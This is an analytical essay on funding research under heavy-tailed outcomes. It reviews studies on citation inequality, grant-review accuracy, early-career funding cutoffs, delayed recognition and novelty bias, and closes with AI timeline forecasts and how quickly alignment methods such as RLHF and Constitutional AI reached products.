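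The formula also implies a heavier tail when each existing member of the population attracts more new items on average. In line with this, *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* reports that OECD countries with more patents per applicant generally had smaller exponents, and so heavier tails, both in the data and in simulations of cumulative advantage. The exponents ran from 1.66 in Japan to 2.37 in Poland, or tail indices of 0.66 to 1.37 if they are density exponents, as is usual in this literature.

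Price's model has a serious weakness, however, because its power law comes from mixing old papers with new ones. With a = 1, as in his version, papers of the same age follow a geometric distribution, which has a thin tail. Redner's papers all dated from 1981 and averaged 8.6 citations. A geometric distribution with that average would put none of the 783,339 papers above 200 citations, but 2,103 passed that mark. Cumulative advantage may well enlarge differences between papers, but something else must also make papers differ.

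Cumulative advantage makes early success weaker evidence of merit, because part of the lead is luck that has compounded. It can also give early funding a large effect, since a small grant may decide which of two equally good projects other researchers adopt. That project's later success would not prove that the funder chose well.

Even without cumulative advantage, a lucky start can look like merit. In the simulation by Scherer and colleagues, every company had the same prospects each month, regardless of its past. Yet three of the four most valuable companies after ten years were already among the top 13 after four, because a company that gets ahead stays ahead unless bad luck sets it back. The company in second place after four years fell to 28th by the end, and its value dropped from $9,748 to $1,715.

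### Differences in talent and in problems

Ordinary differences in ability are too small to explain the data by themselves. If output were proportional to ability, and ability were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean, the top 1% of researchers would produce 1.4% of the total. Either ability varies much more than that, or something else enlarges the differences, such as factors that multiply together or a market that rewards the best.

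Outcomes may be so unequal because problems differ more than the people working on them. Scherer and colleagues simulated races in which several firms compete to develop a product, with random delays, rival entrants and eventual obsolescence. When possible profits were spread evenly over a range, the top tenth of innovations received 23% to 27% of the profits. When possible profits were as skewed as those of American manufacturing industries, the top tenth received 26% to 55%. The results also came closer to real data when the number of competitors did not depend on the possible profits, perhaps because firms could not tell in advance which products would be the most profitable. No version produced profits as unequal as those in the patent data, so these simulations are suggestive at best.

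If talent is the main cause of unequal outcomes, a funder should focus on selecting people and give them freedom to choose their projects. If the main cause is the size or difficulty of problems, choosing the topic matters more, and a funder that cannot recognise important problems early should fund work on several.

### Observations that could separate the models

Multiplying factors together and a lognormal spread of talent produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the shape of the distribution which one explains why outcomes are so unequal. We also often can't distinguish a lognormal from a power law in real data.

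Repeated results by the same people are more informative. Suppose the citations of papers in a field are lognormal with σ = 1.1. If lasting differences between researchers account for a fifth of the variance in log citations, the best tenth of researchers average about 2.1 times the field's mean. If they account for four fifths, the best tenth average about 3.8 times the mean. A funder could estimate the fraction from the correlation between the log citations of pairs of papers by the same author. But authors keep their reputations and collaborators as well as their talent, so a high correlation would not rule out cumulative advantage.

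To isolate cumulative advantage, researchers need cases in which chance gave one of two similar projects a boost, such as natural experiments on funding. If the gap between the projects keeps growing, early success is leading to more success. Share prices provide a weaker test. Scherer and colleagues found that only six of 53 technology companies, including Microsoft, had an early upward price trend that continued to a statistically significant degree. But investors bid up a share as soon as they expect a company to do well, so a company can build on its success for years without its share price showing a steady trend.

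A funder could test the multiplication model by offering the same help, such as an experienced research engineer, to randomly chosen projects of varying strength. If factors multiply, projects that are strong in other respects should gain more from the help than weak ones, whereas if factors add, the gains should be about equal.

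## Prediction studies and natural experiments: can high-impact research be picked early?

The staged plan described at the start works only if early results help identify the exceptional projects. Some researchers have tested this by forecasting later citations from early records or review scores and checking the forecasts. Others have used natural experiments, in which one of two similar scientists received a grant largely by chance. A funder needs both kinds of study, because an accurate forecast doesn't show that extra money would have helped, and a natural experiment can show that money helped without identifying who will do best.

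### When in a career the best paper appears

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least twenty years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last, or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work in chemistry after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists rarely published their most-cited paper more than twenty years into a career, but the number of papers they wrote each year fully explained this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same.

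A researcher's best paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they write, so someone who will write 50 papers and has written five has a 10% chance of having already written the best one. The papers that followed a physicist's best one had about as many citations as those before it, so success didn't come in streaks.

Luck explains only part of why some physicists' papers are cited more than others. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every physicist draws papers from the same distribution, so that careers differ only in length and luck. But physicists whose other papers were cited more also had more highly cited best papers, in a way this model could not reproduce. They then wrote a paper's citations as Q × p, where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck on the particular project. They estimated a variance of 0.21 for the logarithm of Q and 0.93 for the logarithm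 of p, so lasting differences between physicists account for about 18% of the variance in log citations. This is close to the one-fifth case worked out earlier, in which the best tenth of researchers average about twice the field's mean.

Luck averages out over many papers. If a funder averages the log citations of n papers by each researcher, Q accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n) of the variance between researchers. That is 18% for one paper, 40% for three and 82% for twenty, so researchers with long records are much easier to judge. But these figures use ten-year citation counts, so a funder would have to wait ten years after a researcher's twentieth paper to reach 82%. Earlier counts would contain more noise.

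Sinatra and colleagues tested forecasts by estimating Q from a physicist's first 20 papers and predicting the h-index after 40 (a scientist has an h-index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each). The true figure fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists. However, the first 20 papers also count towards the h-index after 40, which makes it easier to predict. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit research early, including people whom a funder might have backed. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that Q could reflect a good university or a fashionable subfield as much as ability.

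### Forecasting a paper from its first years

A funder who has seen a paper's early reception might hope to predict its impact better. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled each paper's citation history using its "fitness" λ, how soon its citations peak, and how slowly they decline. In the model, highly cited papers attract further citations, and every paper's novelty fades with time. The model predicts that a paper will receive 30(e^λ − 1) citations in total, which depends only on its fitness. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations, whichever journal published it.

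They tested the model on papers that the *Physical Review* journals published in the 1960s. They fitted the three numbers to each paper's first five years of citations and predicted a range for its citation count 30 years after publication. The real count fell within the range for 93.5% of the papers. Three older models did much worse, each underestimating the citations of more than half the papers by over two standard deviations.

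The 93.5% figure gives every paper equal weight, so ordinary papers dominate it. The model missed 6.5% of the papers, and the most important 1% could all have been among them. The formula also makes the most-cited papers the hardest to predict precisely. If the estimate of λ is 0.3 too low, the forecast is 17 citations too low for a paper with a true λ of 0.8 and 211 too low for one with a true λ of 3.3.

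Wang, Song and Barabási found that early and long-term citations were correlated for most papers, but that the correlation broke down for the papers with the most long-term citations. They suggest that the more a discovery departs from current thinking, the longer it takes to be accepted. Papers with equal citations after two years also had increasingly different citation counts as time passed. Their model cannot predict which papers a field will take up only decades after publication.

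### Review scores and the best proposals

Most funders have to choose what to fund before there are any results, and rely on expert reviewers. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. All had review scores in the best 20%, roughly the range in which the NIH now decides what to fund.

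Within that range, the scores explained about 1% of the variance in citations. In random pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out clearly. Li and Agha's earlier analysis, *Big names or big ideas* (2015), found that better scores went with more citations, but it included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. Reviewers can probably separate strong proposals from weak ones, but they are much worse at ranking the strong ones.

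The scores may be more useful than the 1% figure suggests. Fang and colleagues also report that each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with 9.6 more citations on average, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. The median grant received about 128 in total. That difference matters to a funder, but it explains little of the variance because the typical prediction error was about 600 citations. When outcomes are this unequal, selecting projects on a signal can noticeably raise the average result even if the signal barely predicts how any one project will do.

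Fang and colleagues note that part of the gap could be spurious. Papers attracted more citations over time, while the NIH funded a shrinking share of applications, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. A small funder would struggle to check this with its own grants. If it backed forty proposals at the 5th percentile and forty at the 15th, the difference in average citations would have a standard error of about 135, larger than the expected gap.

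### An allocation that funds five people

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, moved from predicting research impact to dividing budgets. They compared two consecutive five-year periods for about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions, using OpenAlex, an open database of publications. For each period, they ranked researchers within their institution by number of papers, average citations per paper, and citations of their most-cited paper. They averaged the three percentile ranks into a score between 0 and 1.

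Past scores predicted future ones reasonably well. The number of papers was the most stable measure, and average citations were much less stable. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados then looked for the budget division that would have maximised U = Σ bᵢsᵢ, where bᵢ is researcher i's share of the money and sᵢ is that researcher's score in the second period.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados tried two kinds of rule. One gave everybody something and allowed larger shares for higher scores. Its best version set nothing aside for broad support, and its results kept improving as the money became more concentrated, up to the most extreme setting they tried. The other rule was a lottery weighted by past scores, and its best version funded five people out of about 4,400. They correctly describe this concentration as "a direct consequence of the objective function", but they also attribute it to heavy-tailed outcomes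 and partial predictability. The heavy tail plays no part in it, as two lines of algebra show. Let s_max be the highest score.

Σ bᵢsᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢs_max, because no score is above s_max.

Σ bᵢs_max = s_max, because the shares add up to 1.

The first line is an equality only if all the money goes to people whose score is s_max. This holds however the scores are distributed. If half the researchers scored 0.50 and the top one scored 0.51, the top one would still receive the whole budget. Replacing the scores with expected scores changes nothing, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The algebra therefore favours funding one person rather than five. Perhaps no smaller number was tried, or the five top-ranked researchers did slightly better in the second period than the top one alone.

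The percentile scores also removed the heavy tail before the optimisation began. At an institution with 220 researchers, the top-ranked and tenth-ranked researchers have percentile scores of about 1.00 and 0.96. If citations were lognormally distributed across researchers with σ = 1.1, the first would typically have about three times as many as the tenth. Because scores average about 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, even perfectly concentrated funding could at most roughly double U compared with equal shares.

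Another problem is that U multiplies each researcher's second-period score by a hypothetical share of the budget, even though that score reflects the money the researcher actually had. This assumes that a researcher who receives 880 times the average grant will produce 880 times as much, but the data contain no grants that large.

Diminishing returns would change the answer. Suppose a researcher with score s produces s × b^β from a grant of size b, where β is between 0 and 1. The best division equalises the gain from the last euro given to each researcher, which makes each share proportional to s^(1/(1−β)). With β = 0.5, a researcher with twice the score receives four times the money. With β = 0.9, they receive 1,024 times as much, and as β approaches 1 the whole budget goes to the top. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the top five of 4,400 researchers receive about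 0.3% of the budget, and the top tenth receive 27%.

When returns diminish, the heavy tail affects how a budget should be divided. With β = 0.5, the top-ranked of the 220 researchers in the example would receive about 1.1 times as much as the tenth-ranked if grants were based on percentile scores, but about nine times as much if they were based on citations. The ninefold ratio overstates how unequal the grants should be, because a funder has to use expected citations, which differ less between researchers than the final counts do.

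Sorzano and Pueche-Granados recommend a weighted lottery with a penalty for departing from equal odds. It would cost less than peer review and leave room for unexpected successes. But the funder still has to choose the strength of the penalty, which affects how widely the money is spread, and making that choice well requires measuring how quickly returns diminish.

### Applicants just above and below the line

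Forecasts don't show whether a grant helps its winner succeed. Winners usually have better records than losers before they receive any money, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the grant's effect. A regression discontinuity design avoids this bias by comparing only applicants just above and just below the funding line, whose scores are so close that chance largely decides who gets funded.

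Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this design to Dutch scientists who had recently finished a PhD and applied for an early-career grant of €250,000. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it, a form of cumulative advantage. Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much later funding as the narrow losers, an average difference of about €180,000. Among the narrow winners, 28% became full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

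Early winners attracted more money, but publications, citations and the h-index did not jump at the funding threshold. Winners got more money partly because they applied more often. Among narrow winners, 59% applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of narrow losers. About 44% of the winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, the gap in the share who won the mid-career grant would have shrunk from 16 percentage points to about 11.

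*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) concedes that some advantage for past winners is reasonable if they really are better scientists. But the two Dutch groups were nearly identical when the first decision was made. A funder that treats an earlier grant as evidence of quality would be mistaking luck in an earlier decision, its own or another funder's, for information about the applicant. The lack of a jump in citations is weaker evidence about rare successes. If a grant's main benefit were a small extra chance of a breakthrough, the average record of a modest number of people near the funding cutoff could easily fail to show it.

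*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed two groups of junior scientists for ten years: 561 who had narrowly won an NIH grant, worth $1.3 million on average over five years, and 623 who had narrowly missed one. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person.

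These figures cover only scientists who kept applying for or receiving NIH grants, and a near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. The near-miss scientists who stayed may therefore have been stronger to begin with. To test this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, and they concluded that failure itself had probably improved the people who persisted.

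The people who left also matter to a funder. If the near-miss group lost 12% more of its members, and those people produced no hits, its hit rate would fall from 16.1% to about 14.2% when spread over the original group, erasing most of its advantage. The near-miss group received only $0.29 million less per person from the NIH in the first five years, and about as much as the other group in the next five. The study therefore tests the effect of an early setback more than that of a permanent loss of funding.

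Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won a later grant, a much smaller gap than in the Netherlands. Winners were more likely to apply again, but they didn't get better review scores when they did. Citations after the first decision were about the same on both sides of the line.

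Traag and colleagues also found the setback effect in the pooled data, but only among people who reapplied, and it disappeared when they looked ten years ahead instead of five. They suspect that losers mostly reapply when their recent papers have done well, while winners reapply regardless. Comparing only the people who return would then make failure look beneficial even if it had no effect. Removing weak performers from the winners' group doesn't solve the problem, because that group may not contain enough people with citations as high as the returning losers'. One of the paper's reviewers said the effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. The setback effect is therefore a poor reason to deny anyone funding. The study tracked people only within the same funder, so it may have missed losers who found money elsewhere.

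The main conclusions of the Dutch and American studies come from people near the funding line, where a funder is least sure of its judgement. Traag and colleagues also modelled all the applications, including those far from the line, but whether a grant raised later citations in that model depended on its assumptions. None of the three studies tested whether a funder with reserves should put more into its clear successes. Wang, Jones and Wang found that applicants who scored well above the line went on to do much better than the near-miss group, but these applicants already differed from the others before they were funded.

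### Long grants that tolerate failure

Funders can also back proven scientists by giving them more time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds selected biomedical scientists for long periods and lets them change direction. The NIH mostly funds defined projects, with shorter review cycles and renewal rules that penalize failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records.

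"Incentives and Creativity" could not compare scientists just above and below a funding cutoff, so it combined two statistical methods to study Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators. Propensity-score weighting estimates each scientist's chance of selection from past achievements and gives more weight to the unselected scientists who most resembled those selected. Difference-in-differences then compares how much each group changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed gap between them. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the control group, and their research moved in more novel directions.

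Neither method removes differences that the data do not record. If HHMI's selectors could tell from interviews or reputation that someone was about to do important work, that person's later success would look like an effect of the funding. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the programme's money, prestige, long terms and freedom to change topic. The blog Nintil suggests that the reported effect may be too large to be true. It also expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a narrow elite, and reports that Azoulay himself is unsure how well it can scale.

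If the result is right, it counts against a simple staged plan, such as giving twenty small grants and continuing only the five that look best after a year. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished", but under this plan it would be. Grantees would have a reason to choose projects that will produce something presentable within a year, and they may drop the most original ones. A foundation could reduce this effect by judging the first year on how well a team tested its idea, whether or not the idea worked, though that would be harder than counting results.

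### A few large grants or many small ones

A funder also has to decide how large each grant should be. In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed the arguments and evidence on both sides. According to Sorzano and Pueche-Granados's summary of the review, studies that measure performance find that extra money can bring steep gains up to a certain point and smaller gains after it. Much of the remaining case for spreading money concerns other aims, such as fairness, diversity and the renewal of the research workforce. The performance findings don't fit Sorzano and Pueche-Granados's own objective, in which the last euro always produces as much as the first.

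If a project's gains from funding are steep at first and then diminish, there is a best size for its grant. Suppose a project produces nothing until it has covered a fixed cost F, for staff or equipment, and then produces (b − F)^β from a grant of size b. A funder with many equally good projects gets the most output per dollar from grants of size F/(1 − β). With a fixed cost of $125,000 and β = 0.5, the best grant is $250,000, and a budget of $10 million pays for forty. With β = 0.8, the best grant is $625,000, and the same budget pays for sixteen. A funder can reasonably ask applicants about fixed costs, but has to estimate β from evidence about past grants.

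Larger grants can still be worthwhile if the funder can choose better projects for them. If we ignore fixed costs and assume that a project's impact grows with its grant size b as b^β, ten grants of $1 million will match the total impact of forty grants of $250,000 only if the ten projects are on average 4^(1−β) times as good as the forty. They must be twice as good when β = 0.5 and about 1.3 times as good when β = 0.8.

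The estimates by Sinatra and colleagues roughly indicate whether a funder could choose that well. If the funder knew each researcher's Q exactly, the top quarter of a large pool would average about 1.7 times the pool's mean, and concentrating the budget on them would produce more impact than dividing it evenly when β is above about 0.63. If the funder knew only the ten-year citations of three papers by each researcher, the quarter it chose would average about 1.4 times the mean, and β would have to be above 0.76. These figures come from physicists with long careers. An applicant pool with many people who later left research would probably vary more.

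Direct evidence about β is hard to collect because funders give larger grants to researchers they expect to do well. Comparing large and small grants therefore mixes the effect of the money with the quality of the recipients, which tends to make large grants look better than they are. When studies find diminishing returns anyway, the true returns may diminish even faster. Studies that count only papers and citations could miss other benefits of large grants, such as a shared dataset.

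Germany's Excellence Initiative, which gave extra money to selected universities, provides another, cruder test. According to the literature review in *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”*, most of the winners were already leading or average universities before the programme, and few universities rose or fell in the rankings of highly cited work. One of the studies it reviews found that productivity rose while scientific impact fell. However, a subsidy to a whole university is very different from a grant to one research team, and the winners were not chosen at random.

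Some researchers would spread money more widely. Bol and colleagues suggest making smaller grants to more scientists in fields where materials and equipment are cheap. A reviewer of the replication study proposed shorter fellowships, which would give more people a chance to be lucky, and cited an analysis that found diminishing returns to funding. The reviewer added that applicants would spend more time on applications and be under more stress.

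### What first-year results would need to reveal

Reviewers can reject seriously flawed proposals, and a researcher's record of twenty or more papers is a fairly good guide to the typical quality of their next one. There is much weaker evidence that anyone can pick out early the few projects that will matter most, and a reserve depends on that ability.

The table shows how accurate the signal must be in the staged plan, where five of the twenty projects receive another $1 million each and one project in a hundred is exceptional. It assumes that first-year results are a normally distributed signal, and measures accuracy by how often an exceptional project looks better than an ordinary one.

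| Exceptional project looks better than an ordinary one | Chance it receives follow-on money | Average sum reaching exceptional projects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 25% | $100,000 |
| 54% | 30% | $109,000 |
| 75% | 61% | $172,000 |
| 90% | 87% | $224,000 |
| 100% | 100% | $250,000 |

The second row uses the accuracy of NIH scores in the study by Fang and colleagues. Reviewers gave those scores before the research started, and the scores ranked proposals that had already passed a demanding cut, so a year of work should reveal more. None of these studies measured how much more.

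The sums in the last column are a fair guide to impact only if impact grows in proportion to funding. If it grows with the square root of funding, forty equal grants do better than the staged plan unless an exceptional project looks better than an ordinary one at least 86% of the time. A foundation could measure its accuracy by ranking every project after a year, including those it drops, and comparing the ranking with later results. But if it started twenty projects a year, it would see one exceptional project every five years on average, so it would have to test its judgement mostly on projects that did merely well.

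## Publication histories: late recognition and short AI timelines

A review after one year can only reward projects that show their worth within a year, and some good work takes much longer. Researchers who study publication records use the term "delayed recognition" for a long gap between a result's publication and its wide use or citation. They measure it with citations, which are a flawed guide to a paper's value but show when other scientists noticed it.

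### How common are long delays?

*Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) introduced the name "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. Van Raan measured how long each paper slept (five to ten years), how deeply (deep sleep meant an average of at most one citation a year), and how many citations it received in the four years after it woke. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 received more than 20 citations in the four years after a deep ten-year sleep. Including papers that averaged between one and two citations a year during the sleep brings the total to 359. Strong awakenings are much rarer than weak ones. In van Raan's fitted equation, doubling the number of citations after the sleep divides the number of papers by about 97.

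His most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four. The field had not been ready for the idea in 1986. The paper was recognized after the string theorist Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995, because a colleague at his institute in Santa Barbara remembered that Romans had already described it.

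Van Raan had to choose how long a sleep must last and how strong an awakening must be. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided these choices with a "beauty coefficient". They plot a paper's annual citations and draw a straight line from the point for its publication year to the point for its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations from the line's value and divide the result by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none). The coefficient is the sum of these ratios. A paper with no citations until ten years after publication, when it peaks at 20, scores 90. If it had received two citations in each of the nine years before the peak, it would score 36.

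Ke and colleagues computed the coefficient for 22.4 million papers published over more than a century, all with at least one citation. They found no gap in the scores between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". Van Raan also found a continuous range but considered sleeping beauties rare. The disagreement is mainly over where the label should start. A score of about 33 was enough to enter the top 1% in Ke and colleagues' data, so a paper that slept for ten years and then peaked at eight citations a year would qualify. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that anyone who uses the coefficient to identify sleeping beauties still has to choose a cut-off.

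Among the papers with the highest scores, delays of more than fifty years were common. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a method of summarising many variables with a few, began to rise sharply in 2002. But statisticians had already used the method for decades, so a late rise in citations doesn't always mean that people adopted the idea late. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Specialists in a project's own field may therefore be the wrong people for a funder to ask to judge it.

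A neglected paper is still very unlikely to be a hidden success. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers will stay unnoticed because they are not interesting. However, a funder who cares about the few most important results needs to know what share of important papers started slowly. That share could be substantial even if almost no slow starters succeed, because there are so many of them. If half of a million papers are neglected and one in a thousand of those becomes a sleeping beauty, there are 500 late successes. Most would be modest, but 500 is not small compared with the 1,000 papers in the top 0.1%.

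### Novel papers start slowly

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked for a kind of paper that might predictably be recognised late. They examined the journals cited by 661,643 research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if its two journals had rarely been cited alongside the same other journals. About 89% of the papers contained no new pair. The researchers classed the top 1% in each field as "highly novel".

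One example is a 2001 paper by Peter Klein's group, which discovered how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. The paper connected research on the drug with research on gene regulation and later led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

Over fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year than comparable papers with no new pairs. If 1% of ordinary papers reach that level, about 1.6% of highly novel papers do. The highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being among the least cited tenth instead of the middle 80%. Their greater chance of being highly cited came almost entirely from citations in other fields. They had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but their odds of being among those most cited in their own field were not significantly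 different.

Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the top 1% in the first two years. They pulled ahead in the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new pair but were not highly novel, were behind for the first four years and had no clear lead until the ninth.

These results measure novelty by the combination of journals in a reference list, which is only a rough sign of an original idea. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan also counted a new pair only if a later paper reused it within three years. This removes trivial combinations, but it may also remove novel papers that nobody followed up, which would make novelty look more successful than it is. They checked in an appendix whether their main results depended on this choice. The filter is less likely to explain the delay in recognition, since it should, if anything,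 favour papers that others noticed quickly.

### What early renewal rewards

A foundation holding reserves might review its grants after one or two years and renew those whose papers have attracted the most attention. It would then tend to drop highly novel projects just before they overtook the others. It may also have funded too few highly novel projects in the first place. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan cite an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

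A later review would reduce the bias, but the foundation would have to keep its reserve idle for years or pay for every project in the meantime. Judging the first year by how well a team tested its idea would also help. Alternatively, the foundation could set aside a budget for novel work and review that work in the fifth year.

All these remedies depend on the foundation having time to wait. If an idea must be in use by a certain date, preferring work that others recognise quickly is partly justified, because a result that arrives after that date is worth much less. Many people who fund alignment research believe they face such a deadline.

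### How soon might advanced AI arrive?

Forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi uses the same definition but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He would be surprised, though not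 shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years (2028 or 2029). He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

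The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The forecast defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares that forecast with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong.

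Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts, but not by enough to settle on a date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data on real research work that AI completes much shorter tasks than the standard forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

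The AI Futures forecasts have also changed quickly. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the biggest single reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as the historical pace. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate.

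A funder's deadline is the last moment at which a new result could still change how developers build the systems that matter. That could be earlier than the arrival of AGI or, if governments or companies slow development, considerably later than today's forecasts suggest.

### The same projects under different deadlines

Suppose the time from a grant to wide use of its result follows a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, and a result that comes into wide use after a deadline is worth nothing. Project A would be worth 100 units if it met the deadline, and Project B would be worth 30. The median delay is eight years for A and two years for B.

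The chance of meeting a deadline of D years is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below ln(D/m), where m is the median delay in years. With a three-year deadline, ln(3/8) is −0.98 for A, which gives a 16% chance of arriving in time and an expected value of about 16. For B, ln(3/2) is 0.41, which gives a 66% chance and an expected value of about 20.

| Deadline | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
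|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 7 |
| 3 years | 16 | 20 |
| 5 years | 32 | 25 |
| 10 years | 59 | 28 |

A becomes worth more than B when the deadline is longer than about three years and eight months, and with ten years it is worth about twice as much. If the log standard deviation of the delays were 0.5, A's expected value under a three-year deadline would fall from 16 to 2.5, because A depends on the chance that a normally slow project succeeds unusually fast.

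Nobody knows the deadline, so a funder has to average over the possibilities. Suppose it will be either three years or ten. Project A has the higher expected value unless the funder is at least 90% sure that the deadline is three years, because A is worth about 3 units less than B if the deadline is three years and 30 more if it is ten. Few of the forecasts above give any outcome a probability that high. However, the threshold depends heavily on how much more valuable the slow project is. If B were worth 60 instead of 30, a probability of only about 8% on the three-year deadline would favour B.

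The example also shows that a first-year review can be badly misleading. B has a 24% chance of being in use after one year, and A has a 2% chance. A funder who renewed only projects already in use would be about thirteen times as likely to renew B as A, even if the true deadline were ten years away.

If more valuable ideas generally take longer, a deadline also makes the results that arrive in time less unequal in value. Suppose impact follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, and a project four times as valuable as another is half as likely to arrive in time. The chance of arriving in time is then proportional to impact to the power −0.5, and the tail index among the projects that do rises to 2. The top 1% of those projects hold 10% of the total value, compared with 22% without a deadline. A short deadline therefore weakens the case for betting on rare, very large successes.

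### From first paper to deployed system

Some alignment ideas have reached products quickly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the system learned from their choices. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, made models trained with it the default for paying customers in January 2022, and released ChatGPT that November. It took about four and a half years to get from the first paper to a product, which is longer than a three-year deadline would allow.

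In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. About three months later, in March 2023, the company released Claude, an assistant trained with the method. Anthropic had invented the method for its own models, and much of the groundwork came from earlier research on human feedback.

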